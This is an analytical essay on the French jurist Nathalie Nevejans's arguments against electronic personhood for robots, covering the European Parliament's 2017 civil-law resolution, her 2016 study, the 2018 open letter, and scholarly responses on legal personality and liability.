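# Nathalie Nevejans's case against electronic personhood for robots

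## The European Parliament's proposal, Nevejans's study and the open letter

Electronic personhood is a proposed legal status under which a robot would itself be liable for the damage it causes. The idea became widely known in Europe through the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017. The Parliament asked the European Commission to study electronic personhood as one of several ways to compensate people harmed by autonomous robots. In this debate, an autonomous robot is a physical machine that makes decisions and carries them out without external control. Nathalie Nevejans, a French scholar of private law, had advised against the idea in a 2016 study for the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs. In 2018 she wrote and circulated an open letter in which she and the other signatories urged the Commission not to pursue it.

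### The legal terms

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. A natural person is a human being, who has this capacity by being human. A legal person is a non-human entity, such as a company, to which the law gives legal personality because doing so is useful. Delcker's Politico report *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (2018) traces this practice to the thirteenth century, when Pope Innocent IV granted legal personality to monasteries.

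The main contrast *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) draws between the two kinds of person is that the law can take back what it grants a company, while a human being's most basic rights are inalienable. A court can, for example, dissolve a company, or ignore its separate existence and go after the shareholders.

*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes legal personality as divisible. Children cannot vote, companies can make contracts, and New Zealand treats the Whanganui River as a legal person. A legal status for robots therefore need not include the right to vote or marry. In this dispute, politicians proposed such a limited status, and opponents feared that the first right would lead to others.

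Strict liability does not depend on proof of fault. The European Parliament noted in paragraph 54 of the resolution that the victim must show only that damage occurred and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. An EU directive of 1985 already made producers strictly liable for defective products, but the victim also had to prove the defect. The Parliament doubted that this would be enough for robots that learn from their own experience and so behave in ways nobody foresaw. If a victim could find neither a defect nor a careless human, it would be unclear who should pay. Electronic personhood was one answer to this problem. Delcker reported that some of its advocates imagined a compulsory insurance scheme to which a robot could contribute from its own accumulated wealth.

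### Nevejans and her treatise

When she launched the letter, Nevejans was a lecturer in law at the Université d'Artois, whose law faculty is in Douai. She held the French qualification to supervise doctoral research and sat on COMETS, the ethics committee of the national research centre CNRS. She gave these details in her appeal for signatures, Nevejans (2018), *AI and Robotics*, along with the 1,232-page length of the book on which her standing in the field largely rested.

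That book, *Traité de droit et d'éthique de la robotique civile*, covers both the law and the ethics of civil robotics. LEH édition of Bordeaux published it in early 2017, in a series on science, ethics and society. Nevejans finished the study for the Parliament, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), while the book was in press, and the study's footnotes cite the book's numbered paragraphs on the definition of a robot, the meaning of autonomy, and whether a robot could count as the author of a work under copyright law. She had already published a chapter of almost forty pages on the question of definition in 2015.

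Her later career has moved from robots towards artificial intelligence (AI) in general. By March 2024 a conference programme from the Université de Lille (2024) listed her as professor of private law and criminal sciences at Artois and holder of its chair in responsible AI, "IA Responsable". The Université d'Artois' *Centre Droit Éthique et Procédures (CDEP)* (2026), a profile of her law research centre, describes the chair's purpose as finding ethical and legal ways to design, develop and use AI systems responsibly. In July 2024 she lectured in La Rochelle on the EU's AI Act. Her slides, Nevejans (2024), *Le règlement européen sur les systèmes d'IA*, also list her as director of a university diploma in AI ethics. CDEP's list of events, *Manifestations scientifiques*, shows two conferences under her scientific direction in 2025. One was on exoskeletons, with proceedings to be published by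 Mare & Martin. The other, which she ran with a colleague, was on AI and the job market.

Nevejans still works on liability. She supervised Alison Blondeau's doctoral thesis on how French civil liability law and the emerging European rules deal with AI systems. The Université d'Artois' *Avis de Soutenance* (2026) announced the thesis defence for 30 June 2026.

### From the working group to the resolution

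On 20 January 2015 the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs decided to set up a working group on legal questions about robotics and AI. Members of the industry, internal market and employment committees also joined the group. Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg, was rapporteur, the member responsible for the text. She put her draft report, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), before the committee on 31 May 2016.

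Nevejans completed her study of that draft in October 2016, and the Parliament published it with the usual notice that the opinions were her own. She approved of a common European definition of autonomous robots, an ethical charter for robotics, and a law that legislators would revise as the technology changed. But she opposed electronic personality, and urged legislators to resist calls for a legal personality "based on science fiction".

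The full Parliament debated the report on 15 February 2017 and adopted the resolution the next day. By then the paragraph on electronic persons had moved from 31(f) to 59(f), and its wording had changed.

| | Draft report, paragraph 31(f) | Resolution, paragraph 59(f) |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | None given | "in the long run" |
| What electronic persons would have | "specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good damage | Responsibility "for making good any damage they may cause" |
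| Further use of the status | "applying electronic personality" where robots take "smart autonomous decisions" or deal independently with third parties | "possibly applying electronic personality" where robots take autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties |

In both versions the status was for "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots". What went was any mention of rights.

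The surrounding provisions changed in the same direction. Delvaux had written that robots' growing autonomy made the ordinary liability rules insufficient, and that new rules should address how a machine could itself be responsible. The Parliament only asked whether the ordinary rules were sufficient. In paragraph 31(b), she had suggested that a compensation fund might also receive investments, donations and payments made to robots for their services, which comes close to letting a robot have its own money. The Parliament deleted that half of the sentence but kept the words "not only" in the other half.

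The change that matters most for judging the later controversy is in paragraph 56, and anyone who read only paragraph 59(f) would have missed it. The draft version, paragraph 28, contained the principle that the more autonomous a robot is, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be", which would have moved liability away from people as machines improved. The European Parliament removed that principle and instead tied greater autonomy to greater responsibility for the robot's trainer. It also added that, "at least at the present stage", responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

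The evidence does not show that Nevejans's study changed the Parliament's text, although the text moved toward her position within four months of it. The preamble cites a study on the ethics of cyber-physical systems from the Parliament's own technology assessment panel, but not hers. There was also opposition among members. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a summary of the plenary debate, Kalogeraki (2017) reports that Kaja Kallas, who had written the industry committee's opinion, objected to both strict liability and an electronic personality because they would shift all responsibility onto manufacturers or robots and leave users passive. Lima and colleagues attribute the rewording to a backlash from experts, but they cite the open letter, which they date to 2017. Nevejans wrote that letter more than a year after the vote, so it cannot have caused the rewording.

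The resolution did not create any law. The Commission has the right to propose EU legislation, and the Parliament was using its power under the EU treaties to request a proposal. In paragraph 59 it asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the implications of possible solutions, and listed six, starting with compulsory insurance and ending with electronic personality. The annex set out what the Parliament wanted the proposal to contain. It included compulsory insurance with a back-up fund but no recommendation on electronic persons. Commissioner Carlos Moedas answered in the debate that existing EU legislation already applied to robots and that the Commission was evaluating the product liability directive. According to Kalogeraki, he made no promise about a new status.

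### The open letter

Nevejans wrote the letter in March 2018, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a RENFORCE Blog post by a scholar at Utrecht University. She wrote it then because the Commission was preparing its first communication on a strategy for AI and robotics, and she feared that it might include legal personality for robots. She told colleagues that she had modelled the letter on one by Elon Musk, and she invited them to sign on a website where names appeared after moderation. Her appeal overstated the resolution by describing it as "proposing the adoption of the legal personality of robots", although she added that this was a possible remedy and reproduced paragraph 59(f) in full underneath.

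TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) dates the letter to 5 April 2018. Politico saw a copy before its release on 12 April. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* names Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, among the addressees. The signatories argued that the proposal overrated what robots can do and that no existing form of legal personality suits robots. In the translation printed in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, they also call for European rules to protect robot users and third parties.

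The signatories came from computer science, law, ethics, medicine, industry and politics, and signed for different reasons. Noel Sharkey, emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, told Delcker that the Parliament's position was a "slimy way" for manufacturers to escape responsibility. Sanja Dogramadzi of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory said in Go Tech Awards' *Calls to halt 'electronic personhood' for robots* (2018) that she wanted principles to govern AI, not a legal status for it. Organisations could also sign, and Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital-rights group, did so through its president, Elpida Vamvaka. The Utrecht scholar signed after a seminar on 28 May, having concluded that paragraph 59(f) needed more cautious drafting and more thorough study. At the same seminar, Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU has the power to confer legal personality on robots at all.

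Published figures for the number of signatories differ because the list stayed open. The earliest is "more 100", in Nevejans's own appeal. She wrote the appeal in spring 2018, before she sent the letter, although the website of SIDO, a technology fair in Lyon, dates it 24 October 2018. On 11 April, Delcker reported 156 experts from 14 countries. Two days later, *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, Hansens's report for the news service Agence Europe, gave 162. *European experts against the creation of a legal status for robots* (Deleporte, 2018) gave two hundred on 18 April, and UP' Magazine gave 220 later that spring. The RENFORCE Blog reported 257 by 8 June. The highest figure, 285, comes from *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, which cites a visit to the letter's website on 10 September 2025.

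The Parliament granted robots no rights, and the version of Delvaux's report that it adopted did not even propose rights for study. Much of the press coverage got this wrong. International Finance's *Experts consider legal grants to advanced robots a threat* said the Parliament had passed a resolution "to grant legal rights" to the most sophisticated robots. For Euronews, Cuddy, in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, wrote of "plans to grant robots legal status". The mistake predated the letter. Genethique's *European Parliament* quotes a campaign group, Europe for Family, which had called Delvaux's report "a European legislation to give rights to robots". Nevejans herself worried about what might come later. In CBS News' *Experts Warn That Robots Should Not Be Given Legal Rights*, she argued that legal personality would blur the line between human and machine, so that legislators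 could move gradually towards robot rights.

Delvaux replied on 13 April. According to Hansens, she said that the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights, that it had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status, and that the experts had read only part of her report. This surprised her, because some of them had contributed to the work behind it. She said she preferred to hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent the risk. The resolution supports her account of what the Parliament asked for. Her draft supports her less clearly, because it included the "specific rights and obligations", though nothing in it amounts to human rights for robots.

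Delvaux also told Delcker that she was not sure electronic personality was a good idea and that she had mainly wanted a public debate. The disagreement was therefore narrower than the headlines implied. She was "more and more convinced" that current law could not deal with self-learning machines, while the signatories, by Delcker's account, held that the EU's existing civil law rules were sufficient.

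## What a robot is, and what humans need protecting from

Nevejans bases her objection to electronic personhood on a plain definition of a robot. Her treatise defines it as a physical, powered machine that can act on the real world, perceive its surroundings and make decisions, and that has learned a task. A robot may also be autonomous, communicate and interact, but the definition does not require this. The law professor Serge Slama quotes the definition in full in *Les robots-androïdes, de quels droits fondamentaux ?*.

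In *Comment protéger l'homme face aux robots ?*, Nevejans (2017) uses "learned" broadly enough to cover every robot, because someone has programmed each one to perform a task. A robot doesn't have to learn from its own experience or be autonomous, by which she means able to react to its surroundings without human intervention.

Software agents are not robots under this definition because they have no body, and Nevejans explicitly excludes them. The draft report also required a robot to have a physical support, but the European Parliament later relaxed this to "at least a minor physical support".

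The Da Vinci surgical robot is harder to classify. A surgeon operates it remotely, and Nevejans concluded in her 2016 study that it is not autonomous because a person remains part of the decision-making. She accepted that such machines "might fall into the general category of robots". But her definition requires a robot to decide its actions using information from its surroundings, and a machine that only carries out a surgeon's movements does not obviously do that.

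A robot lawnmower easily qualifies as a robot, and it is autonomous because it works without supervision, so autonomy can be quite modest. A mower might leave its patch and injure a child. Neither the maker nor the owner wants this, but Nevejans points out that anyone could have foreseen it. For her, a robot's behaviour can be abnormal but still foreseeable. She adds that a robot is not inherently more dangerous than an electric pencil sharpener, though people associate different stories with it.

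### "Autonomous" but not "smart"

Because of those stories, Nevejans cared a lot about vocabulary. The draft report described an autonomous robot as acting "independently of external control or influence", and its autonomy as purely technological. Nevejans approved of the word "technological" because it made clear that a robot's autonomy does not come from consciousness. She wanted to delete "or influence", since a robot decides in response to outside stimuli, but the Parliament kept the words.

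Nevejans rejected the term "smart robot", although she accepted that engineers use it sensibly. They apply it to machines that no longer work on a fixed production line and use sensors to adapt to changing surroundings. A 2012 technical standard gives the example of a legged robot walking over uneven ground. She worried that the public would think "smart" meant smart in the human sense, which would make some people more afraid of robots and leave some buyers disappointed with what they bought.

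Her evidence for this is cultural. She cites the Golem, the clay creature of Jewish legend that escapes its maker's control, and the warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. She contrasts Western fear of robots with attitudes in Japan, where the comic-book robot Astro Boy gave people a friendlier picture of them. None of this shows how Europeans would react to the word "smart" in a statute, and people buy smartphones without expecting them to think. The Parliament kept the word "smart" as well.

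Appearance seems a more likely source of confusion. In *Les problèmes juridiques posés par la robotique et l'IA*, slides for a conference in Caen, Nevejans (2017) suggested that a humanoid look leads people to confuse robots with humans, and that this may be one reason some want to give robots legal personality.

### Asimov's laws

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out three laws of robotics in his 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the first two. He later added an overriding law against harming humanity.

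These laws appeared in recital L of the draft report, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016). Under the recital, until robots become self-aware, if they ever do, lawmakers were to regard the laws as directed at the people who design, produce and operate robots, because the laws cannot be converted into machine code. In a news item, the Oxford Martin School (2016) called the paragraph "eyebrow-raising" but found the report as a whole far more sedate than the press coverage.

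Nevejans argued that Asimov's laws cannot serve as legal principles, whether or not anyone can program them, because he made them vague on purpose to generate plots. In her view, applying them to designers also misreads them, because Asimov addressed them to robots.

The vagueness objection is the stronger one, because rules that a novelist wrote to conflict with each other are a poor guide for engineers. The objection about misreading is weaker, because Delvaux wrote that the laws "must be regarded as" directed at humans, which suggests that she was knowingly redirecting them. She wanted to place the duty on people as long as machines cannot understand a rule, and Nevejans wants the same. Nevejans works on roboethics, the ethical rules for people who design, make and use robots. She separates it from machine ethics, which would have robots themselves follow moral rules. Nevejans argues that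 even if engineers built a car that could calculate whether to hit a child or sacrifice its passenger, the car would not understand the moral choice it was making.

In its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament dropped the reference to self-awareness and specified that Asimov's laws apply to the makers and operators of robots "with built-in autonomy and self-learning". This removed the suggestion that robots might one day take over the duties themselves. Nevejans still found it surprising that a parliamentary resolution included a literary device without explaining why it was needed. She did not deny the laws' influence on the field. Her Caen slides name the robotics pioneer Joseph Engelberger and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky among those Asimov inspired.

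### Research into conscious machines

The words about self-awareness also troubled Nevejans because Delvaux seemed to her unconcerned about a development that "could rock humanity". Nevejans proposed that the law treat any research that aims to make a robot conscious, or indirectly has that effect, as potentially dangerous and regulate it strictly.

She argued that it is already difficult to prove that a human being is conscious, so it is unclear how anyone would detect consciousness in a machine. If people accepted that a robot was conscious, they would have to respect its basic rights. Conscious robots would also be faster, more intelligent and almost immortal, she argued, so humanity in its current form would be "doomed to collapse", perhaps through natural selection.

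This is in tension with the rest of her study, where she accuses supporters of electronic personhood of taking their picture of robots from science-fiction novels and films. Those works often feature near-immortal machines that displace humanity. She has a partial defence, since it is consistent to hold that today's liability law should not assume conscious robots and that research policy should guard against a remote but very serious danger. Her Caen slides state that existing robots and AI have no consciousness or feelings and do not suffer.

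Even with that defence, the argument about natural selection fails. A machine could be fast, strong and clever without being conscious, and consciousness alone would not make it any of these. If the fear is that machines will outcompete humans, regulators should watch what machines can do. The difficulty of detecting consciousness is also a problem for her own rule, since a regulator could not easily tell which projects had "indirectly" produced it.

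Nevejans's point about rights is stronger, and even Slama, an opponent, accepts a version of it. He assumes that androids will one day govern themselves, and argues that the question of their fundamental rights will arise if they acquire enough capacity for thought and self-determination. He admits that nobody knows whether they ever will. Nevejans would regulate the research that might produce such androids rather than prepare for their arrival, as Slama would.

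### Human dignity and the nine principles

Most of the dangers Nevejans wants to protect people from are more immediate, such as a badly adjusted care robot, a camera in the bedroom, or a machine that replaces an old person's only visitor. She starts from Article 1 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, under which human dignity is inviolable. She reads the Charter as making dignity the foundation of all other rights, and cites two judgments in which the European Court of Human Rights treats it as central to the European Convention too. Protection against physical injury by a robot follows fairly easily from this, and both texts protect life and bodily integrity in any case.

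Dignity matters more in cases where nobody is hurt. Nevejans draws on French legal writing, in which an act can violate dignity by reducing a person to a thing or an animal. Her example is a feeding robot that automatically lifts food to someone's mouth, regardless of what the person needs or can do. She writes that the inhumanity lies in how people use the robot, not in the robot itself.

A concept this broad can fill almost any gap in the law, which Nevejans regards as a strength. Its breadth also means that two judges could reasonably disagree about whether a given feeding robot is degrading or simply useful.

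In 2016 Nevejans proposed nine roboethical principles. In 2017 she made the right to refuse care part of the principle on harm and sorted the principles by whether existing law could support them.

| Principle (2016) | What it would require | Existing legal basis, according to her 2017 article |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from harm | Robots do not injure people | Human dignity |
| Refusing care by a robot | A right to refuse, and consent beforehand | Human dignity |
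| Liberty | A robot does not impose or forbid behaviour | EU Charter and European Convention |
| Privacy | Consent from the person observed, not from the family | EU Charter, European Convention, French Civil Code |
| Personal data | The user can always stop the robot collecting data | EU and French data protection law |
| Protection from manipulation | People do not come to see a robot as a person | None |
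| Social ties | A robot does not replace all human company | None |
| Equal access | Public funding, insurance or tax relief | EU Charter and UN disability convention |
| Limits on enhancement | Curbs on technology that takes people beyond normal human abilities | None |

#### Refusing care

Some people will find a robot's presence unbearable even if it does them no harm. Nevejans argues that they can refuse a robot for that reason alone, because overriding their refusal would violate their dignity. Carers should also obtain the person's consent before a robot starts work.

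A right to refuse care from a robot is worth little if no human carer is available. Nevejans expects robots to cost less than human helpers, with the risk that machines become "the norm and people the exception". The right to refuse therefore depends on her separate rule that robots must not replace people entirely. The European Parliament came close to her position when it wrote that care will continue to need humans, whose company robots cannot fully replace.

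#### Freedom to decide

Nevejans argues that a robot may not overrule a person for that person's own good. She considers a robot that refuses to give biscuits to an elderly diabetic who asks for them, and a robotic wheelchair that will not move towards a precipice when its user orders it to. A doctor cannot impose a prescription on a patient even when the patient's life depends on it, and a robot should not have more authority than a doctor.

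Nevejans puts limits on the robot's obedience. In 2016 she wanted it to give the user an understandable warning, adapted to their age and awareness, and to refuse outright if an order could endanger other people. In 2017 she added an exception for users whose mental state prevents them from understanding the consequences of their orders.

The analogy with the doctor works well for the biscuits. For the wheelchair, it implies that if the user is mentally capable and nobody else is at risk, the chair should give its warning and then drive on. Few manufacturers would want to sell such a chair. The exception for incapacity creates another problem, because somebody has to assess the user's mental capacity when they give the order. A doctor can do that, but Nevejans does not explain how a robot would, and she holds that robots cannot make moral decisions.

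#### Feigned emotion

Engineers give robots childlike faces, expressive voices and gestures that seem to show feeling in order to overcome people's fear of them. Nevejans grants that this makes elderly people less reluctant to talk to a robot, and that humanlike robots can help in work with autistic children. Under French law, the small humanoid robot Nao is an ordinary product in a school but must meet the rules for medical devices when it is used to treat autistic children.

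Nevejans worries that the emotions robots display are fake and that people may forget this. She wants particular protection for children, troubled teenagers, and people who are elderly, sick or disabled. Her main evidence comes from the American researcher Julie Carpenter, who found that soldiers grew so attached to their robots that losing one shocked them. In 2017 Nevejans also warned of robots built to influence what their owners buy without the owners noticing.

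The military evidence supports a broader worry than the one Nevejans wrote her principle to address. Slama describes a US Army test of a six-legged mine-clearing robot that had to stop because the soldiers could not bear to watch it lose its legs. Nobody had designed the robot to seem affectionate, so if people become attached to machines like it, a rule against feigned emotion will prevent only some of the attachment. The rule also has to separate helpful uses from harmful ones, although both rely on the same technique, and Nevejans did not specify in 2016 or 2017 where the line should fall.

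Her definition of a robot is a problem here too, because it leaves out software. COMETS's *Le phénomène d'attachement aux robots dits « sociaux »* (2024), an opinion from the CNRS ethics committee on which she had earlier sat, deals with the same danger but includes chatbots and other virtual companions. The committee was concerned about emotional dependence, manipulation and withdrawal from other people. It acknowledged some benefits and called for large, long-term studies because the effects on individuals and society are still unknown. Whether a product has a body matters much less for emotional dependence than for physical injury, and many of the products that now simulate care are software.

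The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers software as well as machines. Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It similarly bans exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or poverty. Nevejans would intervene earlier, when someone begins to mistake the robot for a person. The Act also bans systems that infer people's feelings in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but its rules on emotion recognition do not stop a companion robot from simulating feelings. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That may not be enough to meet Nevejans's concern. The psychiatrist Serge Tisseron, whom both she and Slama cite, observes that people who know a robot's emotions are unreal still tend to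 believe in them.

### The Charter on Robotics

The Parliament's own ethical rules are in a Charter on Robotics annexed to the resolution. It contains a code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and two "licences", one for designers and one for users. Much of it overlaps with what Nevejans wanted. Under the engineers' code, people should give informed consent before any interaction with a machine, and under the designers' licence, they must be able to recognise a robot as a robot.

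Nevejans doubted that any of the framework would have legal force. The code of conduct is voluntary by its own terms. Professions usually write their own codes, but this one came from a parliament, so Nevejans feared that it would not fit engineers' practice and that they would have little reason to follow it. A licence normally takes effect through a contract, and the Parliament never explained who would sign one. Under the users' licence, people "are not permitted" to turn a robot into a weapon, but without a contract or statute to make this binding, it is only advice. She also noted that the framework leaves out people who benefit from a robot without using it themselves, such as a patient whose therapist operates a rehabilitation robot.

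The European Parliament wrote that the Charter's code should complement legal measures, and it asked the Commission to take the Charter's principles into account when proposing laws. This answers the complaint about the Charter's legal force only if legislation follows.

Nevejans wanted instead to put the principles into law from the start. Her model was bioethics, where France passed statutes in 1994 after scientists had begun to ask for legal rules. Legislators would set general principles for robotics, and the profession would adapt them to its own practice. She wanted the law to permit or forbid particular uses of robots rather than particular kinds of robot. She also recognised that national law had limits, since people could travel abroad for human enhancement if France restricted it.

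## Why she says no existing model of legal personality fits a robot

In her 2016 study, Nevejans argued that the law has two reasons for treating a non-human entity as a person, and that neither applies to a robot. In the open letter, she and the other signatories rejected three existing legal models. She also told the press that the new status would let manufacturers escape liability, an objection that depends much less on what a robot is than her other arguments do.

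### The argument of the 2016 study

Nevejans wrote the argument as continuous prose, but it has five premises:

1. The law gives personality to a non-human entity either because the entity resembles human beings or because human beings act through it.
2. A robot has no consciousness, feelings, thoughts or will, so the first reason does not apply.
3. As for the second reason, either a person stands behind the robot or the robot acts alone.
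4. If a person stands behind it, the electronic person is a legal fiction that achieves nothing.
5. If the robot acts alone, a mere machine has to take part in legal life by itself, which is impossible today and probably will be for a long time.

Her example of the first reason is the campaign for animal rights, whose supporters point out that some animals are conscious and can suffer. Her example of the second is the company. She cites the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who traced the word "person" to the Latin for a mask, and she says a company with no human being behind it is an empty shell.

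Delvaux's draft had a practical purpose, to make robots answer for damage, and Nevejans recognised that it did not rest on any resemblance between robots and people. Her case therefore depends mostly on the last three premises. She thought the draft treated the robot as acting alone, because of its wording on machine responsibility, which the Parliament later removed. Delvaux told Delcker that the aim was to ensure a robot remains a machine with a human backing it. By that description, the proposal belongs under the fourth premise, on which Nevejans spent much less effort than on the fifth.

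#### Are there only two reasons?

The first premise is incomplete. New Zealand has given legal personality to a national park, Te Urewera. *Apples, oranges, robots* (Pagallo 2018), by a law professor at Turin, includes this among several examples. A park does not resemble a human being. People speak on its behalf, but New Zealand made it a person to protect it, not to give those people a way of doing business.

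Protection is a poor reason to give a robot lawnmower legal personality. But the example shows that legislators use personality for several purposes, and the idea is old. *Does Future Society Need Legal Personhood for Robots and AI?* quotes the nineteenth-century German jurist Savigny, who held that only human beings properly have rights, but that the law can grant them to anything, including ships.

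Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) develop this view in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems, and argue that a society can split the bundle. For example, it could give people who make contracts with an AI system a party they can sanction, without first settling whether the system is conscious. If they are right, the second premise can be true without mattering to the argument.

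#### Robots without minds

Few of her opponents dispute that the second premise holds for existing robots. Pagallo agrees that these robots are not self-conscious, do not suffer and lack human-like intentions, and he regards full legal personhood for them today as nonsense.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, the 2025 paper that contrasts companies with human beings, disagrees with Nevejans about later machines. It finds that the law can adequately treat the AI systems of 2025 as objects. It shares her doubts about the company model, finding a company-like status unsuitable for at least some more advanced systems. But for those systems it tentatively favours a status like that of a human being, including rights that the law cannot take back, and so comes close to recommending the outcome she most wants to prevent.

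#### A human behind the robot

Supporters of electronic personhood usually compared it to a company's legal status. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that the EU should give robots a personality "like companies have". She said this would not mean a robot was conscious or could marry.

The comparison weakens the fourth premise. Every ordinary company has people behind it, but it is still useful because it keeps its property separate from its owners', can outlive them, and gives its creditors a single party to sue. An electronic person with a human representative could do some of this too. Someone injured by a robot could claim against one defendant with its own money, without first working out whether the programmer, the owner or the trainer was at fault.

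Nevejans argues more convincingly a few lines later that compulsory insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would compensate victims far more effectively. That would make electronic personhood unnecessary, which is a weaker claim than saying it achieves nothing. The question also becomes which scheme compensates victims better, and no theory of legal personality can settle that.

#### A robot acting alone

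Nevejans asks how "a carcass devoid of consciousness, feelings, thoughts or its own will" could act in law. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued since 2014 that company law already provides a way. In his scheme, someone founds a limited liability company as its only member. The founding agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides. The founder then withdraws, leaving the company without any members. It can still own property, make contracts and sue, and the program controls it.

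Bayern bases his argument on his reading of statutes, not on a decided case. Under the American model law for such companies, a company is dissolved after 90 days without members, but he reads this as a default rule that the founding agreement can override. Matthew Scherer, another American lawyer, disputes that reading. Bayern and several European colleagues later extended the argument to other legal systems, and Pagallo quotes their conclusion that an AI system could "inhabit" a company and so gain some features of legal personality.

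Even if Scherer is right about the statutes, Bayern has identified the weakness in the fifth premise. Nevejans treats acting in law as requiring a mind, but an act has legal effect whenever the law says it does. Pagallo noted in 2018 that machines could already negotiate deals and execute contracts. The law attributes those contracts to whoever uses the machine, but nobody has to approve each one. This doesn't settle whether legislators should let software run a company with no members, and the possibility could just as well be a reason to close the gap.

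Only the second of the five premises holds as she wrote it, and only for machines like today's. The third divides the possibilities fairly, but that does little to support her argument if neither possibility leads to the conclusion she draws from it.

### Legal agency without full personality

Pagallo thinks both sides confuse legal personhood with legal agency. A legal person has rights and duties of its own, while a legal agent can create rights and duties, often for somebody else, without being a person. He complains that the Parliament never made clear which it meant by "electronic persons", and that opponents such as the letter's signatories reject agency for reasons that count only against personhood.

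One of Pagallo's examples is the European Union, which existed for almost two decades without legal personality and still acted in legal matters. Another is ancient Rome, where the law classed slaves as things although they played a crucial part in trade. A master could give a slave a sum of money or property, the *peculium*, to do business with. This gave people who dealt with the slave a fund to claim against, and it protected the master from ruin if the slave made bad decisions. Pagallo doesn't recommend copying Rome, but he suggests that a modern *peculium*, a register of robots or an insurance policy could make robots accountable without making them persons.

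This answers the 2016 argument well, since that argument concerns personality, not agency. It is a weaker answer to Nevejans's worry about manufacturers, because a robot's fund could protect its maker in the same way the *peculium* protected the master, by limiting what creditors could claim.

The German law professor Jan-Erik Schirmer made a related proposal in 2020 based on the German concept of *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity. An entity with this status is a legal subject for some rules and not for others. An unborn child can inherit under German law, for instance, although full legal capacity begins at birth. Schirmer would treat intelligent machines as legal subjects only where their role as sophisticated servants requires it. The law could then attribute a machine's conduct to the person it works for, much as it attributes an employee's conduct to an employer.

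Schirmer's version avoids more of Nevejans's objections than the Parliament's, because the machine needs no money of its own and a human or company still pays. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* predicts that hybrid statuses will make the law less coherent. That warning is more persuasive for machines that might have interests than for a care robot whose mistakes the law attributes to a nursing home.

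### The open letter's three models

In 2018 Nevejans and the other signatories dropped the general theory and went through the models one by one.

The first model is the natural person. In the English text that Gizmodo quotes, the signatories object that a robot with this status "would then hold human rights", such as the rights to dignity, integrity, remuneration and citizenship. They conclude that this would contradict the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.

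The letter does not explain the contradiction. The Utrecht scholar who signed it offered two possible explanations on the RENFORCE Blog: that robots do not share the history and philosophy on which human rights rest, and that robots' rights might restrict those of humans. The second is more substantial, since a robot's right not to be destroyed could conflict with its owner's property rights or somebody's safety.

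The signatories are probably right that a robot should not have the legal status of a human being, but the Parliament had not asked for that, as Delvaux replied.

The second model is the legal entity, such as a company. The signatories reject it because it implies "human persons behind the legal person to represent and direct it", and they hold that a robot has no such people behind it. This is hard to reconcile with Nevejans's view that a human being should always answer for what a robot does. She could reply that answering for a machine is different from representing it as a director represents a company. But a company has directors because the law requires them, and the law could also require every electronic person to have a human representative.

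The third model is the trust, an arrangement from English law in which a trustee manages property for somebody else's benefit. According to the version in UP' Magazine, this model does not fit a robot because trusts are extremely complex and need specialised skills, a trust would not solve the problem of liability, and it would still need a human trustee as a last resort.

Complexity is a weak reason to reject the trust model, because English lawyers set up trusts routinely. The liability objection is stronger, because in English law a trust is not a legal person. The trustee owns the property and is personally liable to outsiders, so a robot with a trust fund would still need someone else to answer for it. But the signatories reject the company model because there is no human behind a robot, and they reject the trust model partly because a trust would still involve one. Each objection relies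 on a different half of the 2016 argument and has the same weakness as that half.

Pagallo also objects that the list is incomplete, because it leaves out the registers, insurance policies and versions of the *peculium* that scholars had already proposed. Rejecting three models does not rule out creating a new one, which is what the Parliament had asked the Commission to consider.

### Whether rights would follow

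Nevejans also argued in 2016 that legal personality would "unavoidably" bring unwanted consequences. She asked which rights a robot would receive, raising life, dignity, equality with humans, retirement and pay as possibilities. A robot sent into a hostile environment might refuse to cross a dangerous zone. An agricultural robot might demand leave, and a care robot might want a salary before looking after an elderly person. She argued that nobody would buy such machines, so giving robots rights could destroy the market for them.

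Some of this was a fair response to the draft, but the Parliament then removed the references to robots' rights and earnings, so the objection applies much less to the resolution it adopted.

The examples also conflict with her second premise. A machine with no will of its own would not demand leave, whatever its legal rights. If engineers build a robot that will not cross dangerous ground, they have probably programmed it to avoid expensive damage, which does not require legal personality.

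The law can also grant some rights without granting others. Companies have no right to retire, but the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person". A human rights treaty therefore already gives non-human entities a right without treating them as human. According to Pagallo, most companies in the EU, unlike those in the United States, have no privacy or political rights of their own. Nevejans also asked how a robot could have duties when duty is so closely tied to human morals. But a company's duty to pay compensation depends on its having money, and a robot's duty could work the same way.

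American companies have acquired more rights than European ones, which lends some support to her fear that a limited status may grow. But the difference also shows that growth is not inevitable, though the word "unavoidably" implies that it is.

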